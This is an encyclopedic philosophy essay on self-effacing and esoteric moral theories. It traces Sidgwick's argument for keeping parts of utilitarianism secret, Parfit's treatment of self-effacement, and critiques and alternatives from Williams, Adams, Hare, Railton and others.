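# Self-effacing moral theories: from Sidgwick and Parfit to the debate after FTX

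## Sidgwick's case for keeping utilitarianism partly secret

A moral theory is self-effacing if it implies that the people who hold it ought to believe some other theory instead. Derek Parfit gave the idea this name in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Whether a theory could have this implication and still be true is a question that arises readily for theories on which what matters morally is how things turn out, even though the possibility sounds close to a contradiction. On these theories, beliefs matter for their effects just as acts do, and belief in the correct theory might have bad effects.

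Henry Sidgwick put forward a version of this idea more than a century before it had a name. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he argued that utilitarians may have good utilitarian reasons to keep parts of their doctrine from most people. Sidgwick spent his whole career at Cambridge, where he became Knightbridge Professor of Moral Philosophy in 1883. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), his book in many ways marked the culmination of the classical utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. The first edition came out in 1874. In the seventh, published in 1907, the argument about secrecy takes up barely two pages, 489 and 490, near the end of a very long treatise.

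### Outcomes, probabilities and rules of thumb

Consequentialism is the view that the one ultimate moral aim is that outcomes be as good as possible. It applies to acts and, as Parfit stresses, to desires, dispositions, beliefs and anything else that could make outcomes better or worse. In utilitarianism, its best-known form, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of benefits minus burdens. Sidgwick counted only happiness, meaning the surplus of pleasure over pain, and counted it for every being that can feel, including animals and people not yet born.

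Since people seldom know how their acts will turn out, consequentialists usually tell them to go by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Parfit gives the example of a rescuer who can go West or East. Going West brings a 1 in 4 chance of saving 100 lives and a 3 in 4 chance of saving 20, so the expected number saved is 100 × 1/4 + 20 × 3/4 = 40. Going East saves 30 people for certain. The rescuer ought to go West, even though three times out of four this will save ten fewer people than going East. When that happens, going East would have been objectively right, because it would have had the better result, but going West was still subjectively right, given what the rescuer knew. People deserve blame only for acts that are subjectively wrong.

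The example states its probabilities, but in most choices people have to estimate them. Someone who does this in a hurry, perhaps while wanting one answer more than the other, may do worse by calculating than by following a good rule. Consequentialists therefore distinguish a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The criterion is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone thinks about it when acting, and the decision procedure is the method a person uses to choose what to do. Sidgwick made this distinction clearly, writing that the end that supplies the criterion need not "always be the end at which we consciously aim". His stock example was that people who think only about their own happiness tend to end up with less of it, partly because the pleasures of affection come only to those who care about someone else for that person's sake.

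A mother who looks after her children out of love, without calculating, can still believe utilitarianism is true and say so to anyone who asks, so this distinction doesn't by itself lead to secrecy. The argument on pages 489 and 490 goes further, because it concerns what people should believe about right and wrong, and what those who know better should let them find out.

### Rules and exceptions

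Sidgwick's utilitarian is rather conservative. Nobody knows enough to build a moral code from scratch, so he must start from the existing one, regard it as a "machinery of rules, habits, and sentiments" that roughly serves the general happiness, and for the most part obey it. Breaking with it can do several kinds of harm, most of which arise only if other people find out. Their disapproval hurts the innovator and reduces his power to do good. The new rule may be too subtle for the people who would have to follow it, or may demand more self-control than they have. Even a good example can do harm, since it is "easier to pull down than to build up", and a visible breach of one rule somewhat encourages lawlessness in general. The innovator also weakens his own good habits and loses some of the support that people draw from sharing the moral feelings of those around them.

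Still, the existing rules are imperfect, and a utilitarian will sometimes see a case for an exception. Suppose someone asks a man how he voted in a secret ballot, and he lies. Lying is generally bad because it harms the person misled and weakens people's trust in each other's word. In this case, Sidgwick argued, misleading the questioner is useful, and if everyone comes to distrust all statements about how people voted, that helps keep the ballot secret. But anyone in the same position could reason the same way, so the apparent exception is really a more complicated rule, which the utilitarian would be happy for everybody to adopt.

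Some exceptions are justified only if few other people make them. An army may bring down a bridge that a single traveller could cross safely. On utilitarian principles, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children, yet common sense allows any individual to stay celibate because enough other people want families. Immanuel Kant had held that an act is right only if the agent could will its principle as a law for everyone. Sidgwick answered that the principle can include the belief that few others will act in the same way.

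Sidgwick also considers whether a few people may lie when it serves the general happiness, relying on everyone else's honesty. He argues that learning celibacy is permissible does not weaken people's desire for a family, but learning that lying is permissible does weaken their feeling against it, because that feeling comes with the conviction that lying is wrong for everyone in similar circumstances. Once people generally recognise that anyone may lie who likes, the feeling "must be expected to decay and vanish". The few could then no longer rely on other people's honesty, so their excuse for lying would fail if it became common knowledge.

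Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that making such an exception would do no harm. He expected the practical doubts to concern people in unusual circumstances, or "a class of persons defined by exceptional qualities of intellect, temperament, or character". An exception for such a class has a general ground, like the lie about the ballot, but the wrong people may think they belong to the class.

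### How secrecy can make an act right

A utilitarian may be confident that an exception of this kind is sound, and that a community of clear-headed utilitarians would accept it, but still doubt whether his actual neighbours could handle the finer rule. Some might mistakenly apply the exception to themselves, and others might conclude that the old rule had never bound anyone. So he has to consider who is likely to learn of his act or hear his advice, which depends on how openly he acts or speaks.

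For a utilitarian, whether a lie is right can depend on how likely it is to be discovered. To take invented numbers, suppose a lie would produce 10 units of happiness, but imitators would destroy 40 if it came to light. With an even chance of discovery, its expected value is 10 − 20, or −10, and telling it is wrong. With a 1 in 10 chance, the same lie has an expected value of 10 − 4, or 6, and telling it is right if nothing else the agent could do would be better.

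Sidgwick drew some uncomfortable conclusions from this. He held that it may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. It may be right to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another. An act may be right if the agent can do it in comparative secrecy but wrong if he does it "in the face of the world". If he can expect perfect secrecy, it may be right to do what he ought not to recommend even to a friend. The mildest of these claims has obvious modern uses, such as in deciding how much to ask people in rich countries to give to strangers. In a passage from *One World* (2002), which appears beside Sidgwick's in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, Peter Singer concludes that if a very demanding standard would put people off morality altogether, moralists ought to advocate a less demanding one,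 regardless of how much people actually ought to give.

Sidgwick called his own conclusions paradoxical. He admitted that ordinary people reject esoteric morality, which a few believe and act on while keeping it from the majority. He also thought that this attitude does a great deal of good. Disapproval can restrain only the acts that become known, so he thought it would be foolish to give moral encouragement to people's existing tendency to hide what they do wrong. He added that concealment usually makes the concealer less truthful.

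But if it is useful for people to believe that secrecy never makes a bad act good, then teaching them otherwise is harmful, even if that belief is false. Sidgwick accepted this, writing that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric", where "expedient" means conducive to the general happiness. If the doctrine proves hard to hide, the next best thing is for it to remain contrary to common sense.

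He then widened the claim from particular exceptions to the whole theory. A utilitarian might reasonably wish that "the vulgar", meaning ordinary people, "should keep aloof from his system as a whole", in so far as its vague and complicated calculations are "likely to lead to bad results in their hands". This comes closest to what Parfit later called self-effacement, and it is the least well supported part of the argument. It is hard to deny that publicity can do harm, but Sidgwick also predicted that most people would do harm if they became utilitarians, and he offered no evidence for this here beyond the difficulty of the calculations. Earlier in the same chapter he remarked that sensible people already weigh up happiness in roughly the utilitarian way when they choose a profession, or decide whether to marry and where to live. Presumably he was worried about people applying the same rough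 weighing to the moral rules themselves. He did observe that where a profession or a section of society has relaxed some ordinary rule, the change usually suits the individuals concerned more than the public.

The passage also contains no test by which a utilitarian could tell whether he is one of the "enlightened few". This matters because the person who judges that a secret exception is safe will often be the person who wants to make it. Bernard Williams later attacked the arrangement as "Government House" utilitarianism, a reference to colonial rule, while de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended it in *Secrecy in consequentialism*.

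### Enlightened utilitarians and everyone else

Sidgwick hoped for a society of enlightened utilitarians, in which no part of morality would need to be secret. There, "this swarm of perplexities and paradoxes would vanish", because nobody could expect other people to act on principles different from his own. A man could not excuse a lie by counting on the honesty of others, since everyone in his position would reason as he does. Exceptions with a sound general ground would remain, but people could discuss them openly because everyone could understand and apply them properly. Sidgwick wrote that any enlightened utilitarian must want such a society, because conflict between moral opinions weakens morality against temptation.

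Sidgwick thought some moral conflict might be a necessary evil in actual societies, which contain people at "many different degrees of intellectual and moral development". It could even be best for one person to do an act and for his neighbours to blame him for it. His example was rebellion, which most people think is sometimes morally necessary. They also think that governments should always resist rebellions vigorously and punish at least the ringleaders severely when a rebellion fails, since otherwise people would rebel without sufficient cause. Such repression needs the support of strong public opinion condemning rebels as wrongdoers, rather than as people who misjudged their chances. A utilitarian who believes that a particular rebellion is justified "cannot really join in the disapproval", but he may think it best to leave that disapproval alone.

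Sidgwick's argument does not give utilitarians a general licence to break ordinary moral rules. He expected most of their moral reform to consist of enforcing old rules more strictly, especially against conduct that shows a lack of public spirit. Where one section of society has a laxer code than the rest, he expected an enlightened utilitarian to try, in most cases, to remove the difference, usually by getting the ordinary rule enforced there too. He also did not offer the argument as a reason to doubt utilitarianism, since every step of it uses the general happiness as the test.

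Parfit writes that Sidgwick "regretted his conclusions", citing Sidgwick's remark that "the deepest truth I have to tell is by no means 'good tidings'". But Sidgwick was describing his philosophy as a whole, which ended in an unresolved conflict between self-interest and duty, and that conflict may have been what depressed him. The firmest evidence that he regretted his conclusions about secrecy is in the *Methods*, where he calls them paradoxical and looks forward to a society that would not need them.

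It is odd that Sidgwick put his case for keeping a doctrine secret into a book that went through five editions in his lifetime. He may have done so partly because he was not writing as a moral reformer. In his preface he says that his immediate object is "not Practice but Knowledge", and complains that the desire to edify has held back the study of ethics. In a footnote to the argument about secrecy, he points out that common sense itself condemns expressing in public speeches some disturbing opinions "which may be legitimately published in books". He also didn't expect many readers. In a letter to his friend H. G. Dakyns, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judged his contribution to ethics just worth giving "for a few speculatively-minded persons".

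Sidgwick had already had to decide in his own life when to speak openly. In 1869 he resigned his fellowship at Trinity College because he could no longer in good conscience subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine. He later said that much of the thinking in the *Methods* began with that difficulty. The next year he published a pamphlet asking preachers to be as sincere and exact as scientists. After that he stopped criticising the church in public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his reason was utilitarian, since he had apparently concluded that further open attacks on organised religion would not serve the general happiness.

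## Parfit's argument that a theory can tell us not to believe it

Sidgwick reached his conclusions about secrecy by asking when a utilitarian may break ordinary moral rules. Parfit asked more generally whether it counts against a theory that it defeats itself, meaning that people who follow it do worse by its own standard than they would have otherwise. In the first chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that this common objection often fails, and that a theory could be the best one even if nobody ought to believe it.

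### Rational irrationality

His first example is the Self-interest Theory, which is a theory of rationality rather than morality. It gives each person one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well as a result. A man who steals whenever he expects to get away with it may keep going to prison, but the fault is his incompetence, not the theory. The interesting cases involve people who make no such mistakes and still do worse because of their motives.

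Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She also believes that whatever makes her happiest is best for her. She often works until she collapses from exhaustion, and is then depressed for a while. If she worked less, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. But to reliably stop in time, she would have to care much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be worse still. So Kate is better off caring this much about her books, even though it sometimes leads her to do what is worse for her.

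The Self-interest Theory does not fail on its own terms here, because it applies to motives as well as acts. It implies that Kate's overwork is irrational, but also that it would be irrational for her to get rid of the desire that causes it. Kate can accept both claims and say that she is not irrational even though her act is.

To show that this is not a verbal trick, Parfit adds a case, inspired by Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which almost anyone would accept the combination. A robber threatens to start shooting a man's children unless he opens his safe within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family, since they could describe his car. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for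 a short time, and he drinks it. Soon he is asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it made him act irrationally.

Beliefs work the same way. On a desert island, one man enslaves another by threatening to blow them both up with a bomb, and he always carries out his threats. The slave can free himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats, but only if he comes to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The risk is small and the gain is great, so the Self-interest Theory implies that he should acquire the belief. He does, and it frees him. Later the other man forgets about the change and demands a coconut under the same threat. The former slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. It was rational for him to acquire the belief,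 even though it led him to refuse the coconut, which was irrational.

If everyone would be better off believing some other theory of rationality, the Self-interest Theory would be self-effacing. But Parfit insists that "to be self-effacing is not to be self-defeating". People who followed the theory by giving it up would make their lives go better, which is all that it requires of them.

### A world of pure do-gooders

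Parfit then applies the same reasoning to consequentialism, or C. He calls people who are always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best "pure do-gooders". A world of pure do-gooders might be better than the actual one, but he claims it would be worse than a world whose inhabitants had certain other motives that humans can have.

One reason is that most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires, because they would spend most of their time trying to improve the world as a whole. Total happiness would probably be far lower, even if each of their acts was the best one open to them.

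They would also make mistakes, because people tend to deceive themselves about the effects of what they want to do. Someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best. It would therefore be better if people had a strong disposition not to kill, which gave way only when they believed that killing would make the outcome very much better. Parfit says the same, less strongly, about deception and coercion. This doesn't quite fit his framework, because the harm comes from mistaken acts, which is the kind of failure he had blamed on the thief. But it may matter more in practice, because even a single do-gooder can deceive himself about a killing, while happiness falls steeply only if a great many people become do-gooders.

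Parfit thinks a world of do-gooders would probably be worse, though he does not try to prove it. He adds that most people could not become pure do-gooders anyway, so consequentialists have to ask what other motives to encourage. He also accepts that, as things are, C may require a few people to give up close personal ties and become do-gooders, because they could prevent so much suffering.

If everyone were a pure do-gooder and things went worse as a result, consequentialism would not have failed in its own terms, because it implies that people ought to lose this disposition if they can.

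### Blameless wrongdoing

People who lack a do-gooder's disposition will sometimes knowingly make the outcome worse. Parfit's example is Clare, who can either give her child some benefit or give much greater benefits to an unfortunate stranger. She benefits her child because she loves him. As a consequentialist, she may believe that she has acted wrongly, even if she counts parental care as good in itself. But strong love for her child belongs to one of the best sets of motives she could have, and it would be wrong to cause herself to lose it. Parfit calls her act blameless wrongdoing. Clare need not feel remorse or intend to act differently next time.

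Nothing forced Clare to choose her child, and a critic may say she could have kept her love and still helped the stranger. She answers that she would have done so only if her motives had been different, and that different motives would have made things worse overall. She admits that if people can sometimes act against their strongest desires by an effort of will, she is bad, but "only in a very weak sense". The effort would be very hard, and it would be wrong to make it easier by loving her child less.

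This defence is harder to accept when more is at stake. In another version, Clare saves her child's life and several strangers die. The outcome might have been better if she had never loved him. Parfit replies that she had no reason to expect such a choice and could not have stopped loving him in time to save the strangers. Clare's blamelessness therefore depends on human psychology and on what she could foresee, and someone who expected to face such choices every week could not use this defence so easily.

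Parfit argues that acting on this love can be wrong even if Clare ought to have it. He supports this with a case he calls My Moral Corruption. A criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man knows that the criminal will later use the film to blackmail him, and that he will help with minor crimes to save his career. He ought to agree anyway, because otherwise his children will die. The criminal also threatens to kill them if the man abandons his career, so it would be wrong to escape the blackmail that way. But if he simply refuses to help with a crime, he will lose only his career. Helping is therefore wrong, even though he ought to have made himself disposed to do it and ought not to lose the disposition.

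Parfit makes the same point about beliefs by supposing that Satan exists and God does not. Satan cannot change which moral theory is best, but he can make belief in that theory have bad effects by the theory's own standard. If the best theory is utilitarianism, he ensures that believing it is worse for everyone. If the best theory forbids deceit, coercion and injustice, he makes the people who believe it more deceitful, coercive and unjust. People should then make themselves believe something else about which acts are right or wrong, but Satan's interference would not be evidence that this other belief was true.

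### When consequentialists should believe something else

Clare still believes consequentialism while acting against it, and this state of mind may not be stable. People who often think they are acting wrongly but needn't feel bad about it may stop taking wrongness seriously. Perhaps the desire to avoid wrongdoing lasts only in people who think it should always come first, and who feel remorse when it doesn't. If so, the outcome would be better if people did not believe consequentialism. Parfit doubts this, but he works out what would follow.

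On some versions of consequentialism, stealing is bad only when it makes the outcome worse. Yet things may go better if people believe that stealing is wrong in itself and feel remorse when they steal. If the same is true of many other kinds of act, consequentialism is self-effacing. It might then be better for people to believe an improved version of what Sidgwick called common-sense morality, one that demands much more of the rich. Parfit suggested that it might be best if people in the richer nations, who at the time gave the poor less than one per cent of their incomes, gave at least a quarter or even half.

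Changing the belief would be difficult, because the harm a belief does gives people no reason to think it false. Parfit imagines that hypnotists might change people's beliefs, and that parents might bring up the next generation differently. Everyone would have to forget how and why they had acquired their new beliefs, and the process would have to be hidden from future historians.

Complete self-effacement is dangerous because people forget the original theory. Suppose that the replacement is the best morality for people to believe now, but that new technology later changes the world, and belief in it begins to raise the risk of a disaster such as nuclear war. Consequentialists would see the need for a change, but by then there would be none left. People who believed the new morality would not revise it just because believing it had become dangerous. So if everyone gave up C, the long-term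 results might be much worse, even if the short-term results were good.

For this reason Parfit concludes that consequentialism is at most partly self-effacing. It might be better if most people believed something else, but a few should go on believing consequentialism and preserve convincing evidence of how the others came by their beliefs. These few would need no special status, and they would do nothing unless the common morality became disastrous. They would then produce the evidence, which would undermine people's belief in that morality.

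This is a good argument against letting the theory disappear, though it probably underestimates how well people who no longer believed it could recognize harm. Common-sense morality includes a duty to prevent harm, and many people who are not consequentialists have campaigned against nuclear weapons. But they would lack a reason to revise a moral belief merely because holding it does harm. The safeguard is less convincing than the case for having one. It works only if the few judge correctly when to speak, the public believes them, and whatever people believe next is better. It also brings back Sidgwick's esoteric morality.

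An esoteric theory differs from an indirectly self-defeating or self-effacing one. Clare can deal with indirect self-defeat by having motives other than a do-gooder's, while still believing consequentialism. Consequentialism is self-effacing only if people ought to stop believing it, and esoteric only if those who still believe it should hide it from others. If it were wholly self-effacing, it could not also be esoteric, because no believers would be left to hide it.

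Parfit argues only that these features would not refute consequentialism, not that it is true. He writes that he is "not yet convinced that C is the best theory". In the case of self-effacement, he says that even whether it refutes the theory depends on what kind of thing morality is.

### Objections from Adams and Wiland

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a long review of the book, thought that Parfit was too lenient with both theories. On Parfit's version of the Self-interest Theory, the supremely rational disposition is never to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Some people may have this disposition and be unable to lose it. By the theory's standard they are supremely rational, yet their lives go worse because of this disposition. Adams asks why this does not count as failure in the theory's own terms, since people judge dispositions as well as acts to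 be rational or irrational. This seems a fair criticism of the Self-interest Theory as Parfit states it, but it does not apply directly to consequentialism. There he defines the best motives as those with the best effects, so the pure do-gooder is not the ideal.

Adams objects to the idea of blameless wrongdoing because, if Clare is fully responsible for her act and neither blame nor remorse is appropriate, it isn't clear what she means by calling the act morally wrong. She might mean that some other act would have served the ends of morality better. But that would make a consequentialist account of wrongness true by definition. Adams thinks acting wrongly differs importantly from failing to produce the best outcome, and that much of the difference has to do with blame and remorse.

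Adams makes a similar argument about self-effacement. He argues that when people call a kind of conduct wrong, part of what they mean is that it should generally be publicly discouraged. A claim in nuclear physics can be true but too dangerous to publish, because its content has nothing to do with publication. The content of a moral claim is partly about what should be publicly discouraged, though the claim can still be objectively true. Adams allows that it might occasionally be right to lie about moral principles, but he thinks that someone who affirms a principle while denying that people should generally teach it is not affirming it as a moral principle. On this view, if consequentialism is self-effacing, that is a reason to think it is not a theory of right and wrong.

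Parfit could stop calling Clare's act wrong and keep most of his view. Clare would still believe that helping the stranger would have been better, and that her theory required it. Adams's account also seems to give an odd result in Satan's world. If teaching people that cruelty is wrong made them crueller, perhaps nobody ought to teach it, but it is hard to believe that cruelty would then stop being wrong.

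Wiland (2008), in *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories*, objects to the move from acts to dispositions. He argues that whatever makes people fail when they try to do the acts a theory recommends can also make them fail when they try to adopt the dispositions it recommends, because the problem lies in the nature of choosing. A man who deceives himself about whether his rival's death would be for the best might also deceive himself about whether ruthlessness is a useful trait.

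How much damage this does depends partly on empirical facts. People may be calmer when they choose their habits than when they choose their acts, and Clare presumably did not need to calculate to love her child. Parfit could also answer, as he does about Satan, that a theory may be true even if people are bad at achieving its aims by any method. But if Wiland is right about many real cases, consequentialists cannot rely on choosing a good character to protect them from their own errors.

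### Do rival theories do better?

Parfit thought direct self-defeat more serious. A theory is directly self-defeating when its aims suffer because people succeed in doing what it recommends. Later in the book, he argued that common-sense morality has this problem, and Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, counts this among the most interesting results of Parfit's early work. In one example, poor fishermen share a declining stock of fish. Whatever the others do, each can feed his own children slightly better by not limiting his catch, but if none limits his catch, all the children are much worse off. Adams was unpersuaded, because common sense already tells the fishermen to agree on limits and not to cheat. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, goes further and argues that even direct self-defeat is not in itself a reason to reject a theory. Advice can be right for each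 person, given what the others will do, even if everyone would do better by jointly following different advice.

In 1976 Michael Stocker described a man called Smith who visits a friend in hospital because he has worked out that it is his duty. The friend is disappointed, and Stocker concluded that modern moral theories force people to separate their motives from the reasons that justify their acts. Simon Keller replied in 2007, in *Virtue Ethics is Self-Effacing*, that virtue ethics, which explains right action through the character of a virtuous person, does the same. Woodcock (2021), in *Virtue Ethics Must be Self-Effacing to be Normatively Significant*, retells Keller's example of three people who help a family of hikers set up camp in a storm. Arthur helps because the hikers are cold, wet and tired, Benjamin because he wants to do something generous, and Christine because she wants to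 do what a fully virtuous person would do. Arthur seems the most admirable, although only Christine is thinking about what makes the act right according to virtue ethics.

Martinez (2011) replies in *Is Virtue Ethics Self-Effacing?* that the charge rests on a misunderstanding of the ideal agent's role in virtue ethics. Others say that a person of mature practical wisdom simply responds to the hikers' needs. Woodcock sides with Keller, because consequentialists and Kantians can also recommend that kind of moral education, and because only a perfectly wise person would never need to think about what justifies an act. But Keller's charge is weaker than the one Parfit considered. Arthur could believe virtue ethics without thinking of it in the storm, just as Clare believes consequentialism. The example shows that virtue ethicists also have to separate justification from motive, but it gives them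 no reason to want people to believe a different theory.

### Parfit's later view

Parfit later moved away from the consequentialism of *Reasons and Persons*. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, traces the change through the three volumes of *On What Matters*. In the first two, published in 2011, Parfit argues that the best versions of Kant's ethics, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same moral rules. According to rule consequentialism, acts are wrong if they break the rules whose general acceptance would make things go best. In the third volume, published the week he died in 2017, he argues that rule consequentialism is more plausible than the view that each act should have the best consequences.

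In that volume he also considered a mixed population, in which some people are pure consequentialists and the rest accept an improved common-sense morality. He dismissed it, arguing that "everyone ought to have the same moral beliefs" because moral truths are true for everyone. Hooker finds this surprising, because Parfit had done so much to separate which moral beliefs are true from which ones people ought to have. The later argument seems to treat these as the same question, since moral truths were also true for everyone in Satan's world, yet it was better there for people not to believe them.

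## Williams's objections and the dispute over secret morality

Bernard Williams described self-effacement before Parfit named it. In the two halves of *Utilitarianism* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defended act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences, and Williams attacked it. Williams argued that total utility might be greatest if hardly anyone accepted utilitarianism. He left open whether this would show "that utilitarianism is unacceptable, or merely that no one ought to accept it".

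### A theory that nobody uses

Williams thought utilitarian habits of mind could do harm, for two main reasons. First, many of the qualities people value in one another, such as spontaneity, are hard to keep while checking that they are for the best. Second, utilitarians may make conflicts worse. A utilitarian has to take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this can raise the stakes, which justifies a stronger response, and so on. Each step may be justified when it comes, even though both sides can see that the whole process will be disastrous. Williams thought people needed a firm disposition to hold back, even when this has bad results in the particular case, and that they would have to be brought up not to think about such situations in a utilitarian way.

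Smart allowed people to act from other motives, and treated utilitarianism as an account of which acts are right. Williams replied that the question of which acts are right matters to a utilitarian mainly when someone is deciding what to do, so an account of right acts is also an account of how to decide. If utilitarians stop giving an account of how to decide, and ask only that people think in whatever way is best, their theory "determines nothing of how thought in the world is conducted". Williams held that such a theory would not be worth calling utilitarianism.

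One of his examples shows how strange the result could be. A utilitarian government, finding that its citizens are becoming reckless, sets up a reservation for people with a magical or Old Testament morality and secretly televises the bad results of their way of life as a warning. If the broadcasts work, much of what the residents do is right by the utilitarian standard. But the viewers have to think it wrong, and the residents think it right for reasons no utilitarian accepts.

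Parfit found Williams's conclusion puzzling, because some ways of thinking have better results than others, so requiring people to think in the way that is for the best is a fairly specific demand. He also rejected the claim that a wholly self-effacing theory would cease to be effective. If everyone once believed consequentialism, and gave it up because other beliefs would have better results, then their new beliefs and the better outcome would both be effects of the old belief.

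This second reply applies only to people who used to be consequentialists. If the most useful beliefs had arisen by luck, the theory could still be true even though nobody had ever done anything because of it. Williams's objection is more damaging to a utilitarian who, like Smart, offers the theory as a way of deciding what to do, because he may have to advise people not to use it.

### Government House

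Smart had also considered what a utilitarian should do in a society with magical beliefs. He thought it might be best to praise and blame people by the local standards, since trying to introduce utilitarian ones could cause confusion. Williams said this reminded him of colonial administrators. In 1982 he and the economist Amartya Sen used the phrase "Government House utilitarianism" in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and Beyond*. Williams applied it to Sidgwick in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), arguing that Sidgwick's distinction between theory and practice had become a distinction between two classes of people, the enlightened few and everyone else.

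The argument behind the phrase is about manipulation. Suppose a government is utilitarian and most of its people are not. The people may demand things other than utility, such as justice. If the government ignores these demands, it has to keep power by some means other than responding to the public. If people make no such demands because their non-utilitarian wishes concern only their private lives, Williams thought the government must have encouraged this. He allowed that relations could be decent in an unequal society whose members had never imagined an alternative. But utilitarian rulers could not be innocent in this way, because they believe in deliberately changing people's attitudes.

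Williams made a similar point about blame. People respond to blame partly because they think it is fair. If they learned that the people blaming them cared only about the effects, they would take it less seriously, so blame works only while most people misunderstand it.

Parfit agreed that nobody could welcome a Government House morality, but he did not think this was a reason to doubt the theory. Singer later gave a different answer. He told the podcaster Joe Walker that the colonial belief that one nation is wiser than others and entitled to rule them is objectionable, but that esoteric morality does not depend on it. This is true, but it does not rebut the argument about manipulation, which would apply equally to an elite drawn from every class and nation.

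The Government House objection is mainly about respect for the people kept in ignorance. It would refute utilitarianism only if treating people this way were wrong even when it had the best results, which utilitarians deny. Someone already sure that it is wrong has a reason to reject the theory, but it is the same kind of reason that other counterexamples provide.

### The theorist and the person who lives by the theory

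R. M. Hare tried to keep the benefits of Sidgwick's arrangement without dividing society in two. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles learned as children. These are more than rules of thumb, because people feel great repugnance at breaking them and indignation when others do. At the critical level, people use utilitarian reasoning to choose these principles and to decide what to do when they conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" incapable of it. Real people are a mixture of the two. They should rely on intuitive principles most of the time, because when they calculate in everyday situations they usually get the answer wrong, often in their own favour.

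Everyone in Hare's society could believe utilitarianism, so secrecy would be unnecessary. But Williams thought that Hare had moved the division between Sidgwick's two classes into each person. When a woman reflects calmly, for example, she regards her loyalty to a friend as a means to good results. But it produces those results only if she values the friend and the loyalty for their own sake the rest of the time. Williams doubted that a person could alternate between real commitment and such thoughts on a schedule. To stop the thoughts from weakening her loyalty under pressure, she would need "some kind of willed forgetting".

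Williams also denied that Hare's critical thinker could separate the theorist in herself from the person whose dispositions she was theorising about. In an essay on Sidgwick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* quotes, he argued that nobody can step completely outside himself and evaluate all the commitments that give his life its substance. This is convincing if the evaluation has to cover everything at once. But people often examine one habit while relying on others, and Williams recommended this kind of reflection. Hare's critical thinker could do the same, though she would then have a weaker claim to have justified all her dispositions by their utility alone.

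Peter Railton's answer, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), does not require people to switch between levels. His sophisticated consequentialist is committed to living in the way that has the best effects, but not to any particular method of making decisions. Railton compares this person to a tennis player whose obsession with winning makes him play badly. The player wins more if he thinks about the game instead, while still wanting to win.

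Railton's main example is Juan, who is devoted to his wife, Linda. A friend asks how he can justify doing so much for her when other people need help more. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone was always asking whose need was greatest. He acts out of love, but he would try to change how he lived if he came to think it morally indefensible. In a further example, the couple work in different cities and Linda is depressed. Juan pays for an extra journey to see her, although the fare would do more good if he gave it to charity. Much as Parfit does with Clare, Railton accepts that the journey may be wrong by the consequentialist standard, and that it may still be best for Juan to have a character that leads him to make it.

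Williams could object that Juan's love depends on a condition that has nothing to do with Linda. But the condition is weak, and most people would think worse of a man whose devotion would survive any discovery about the harm it did to others. Juan can go for years without thinking about the standard, so he has nothing he needs to forget. Railton's view seems to answer the worry about divided minds better than Hare's, at least for people whose ordinary attachments rarely do serious harm.

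In *The 'Two Hats' Problem in Consequentialist Ethics*, Goldstick (2002) defends a more divided life. He thinks that a largely deontological conscience, which treats some acts as wrong in themselves, will probably lead to the best consequences. He admits that such a conscience is painful for a consequentialist, and that the strategy is at best a "counsel of imperfection". But he argues that it need not be impossible, inconsistent or self-deceptive if ethical cognitivism is true, meaning that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false. Presumably this matters because a person's feelings can conflict with his beliefs, as when someone is afraid of flying but believes that it is safe. If moral judgements were feelings or attitudes, a consequentialist with deontological feelings would be closer to contradicting himself.

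Hare and Railton both describe people who can believe consequentialism safely, but neither shows that the theory could never be self-effacing. If Williams is right that believing it tends to damage people's other commitments, consequentialists have a reason to want fewer people to believe it, which raises the problem of secrecy again.

### The publicity condition

Some philosophers think that a secret morality is impossible in principle. The publicity condition requires that an acceptable moral theory be one that everyone could accept and openly acknowledge. The idea is now most closely associated with John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice on the understanding that everyone would know and accept them. Rawls traced the idea back through Kurt Baier to Kant. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, explains that the condition would require moral rules to be suitable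 for teaching to children, for guiding people's conduct and their reactions to the conduct of others, and for justifying one's actions to other people.

Parfit thought that how much this condition matters depends on what morality is. If a moral theory can be true in a straightforward way, it may be true even if nobody ought to believe it. But if morality is a social product, or is whatever people would agree on under ideal conditions, a theory that people cannot openly share may fail to be a morality, much as a secret rule may not count as a law. Parfit said it would take at least a book to decide between these views, and he left the question open.

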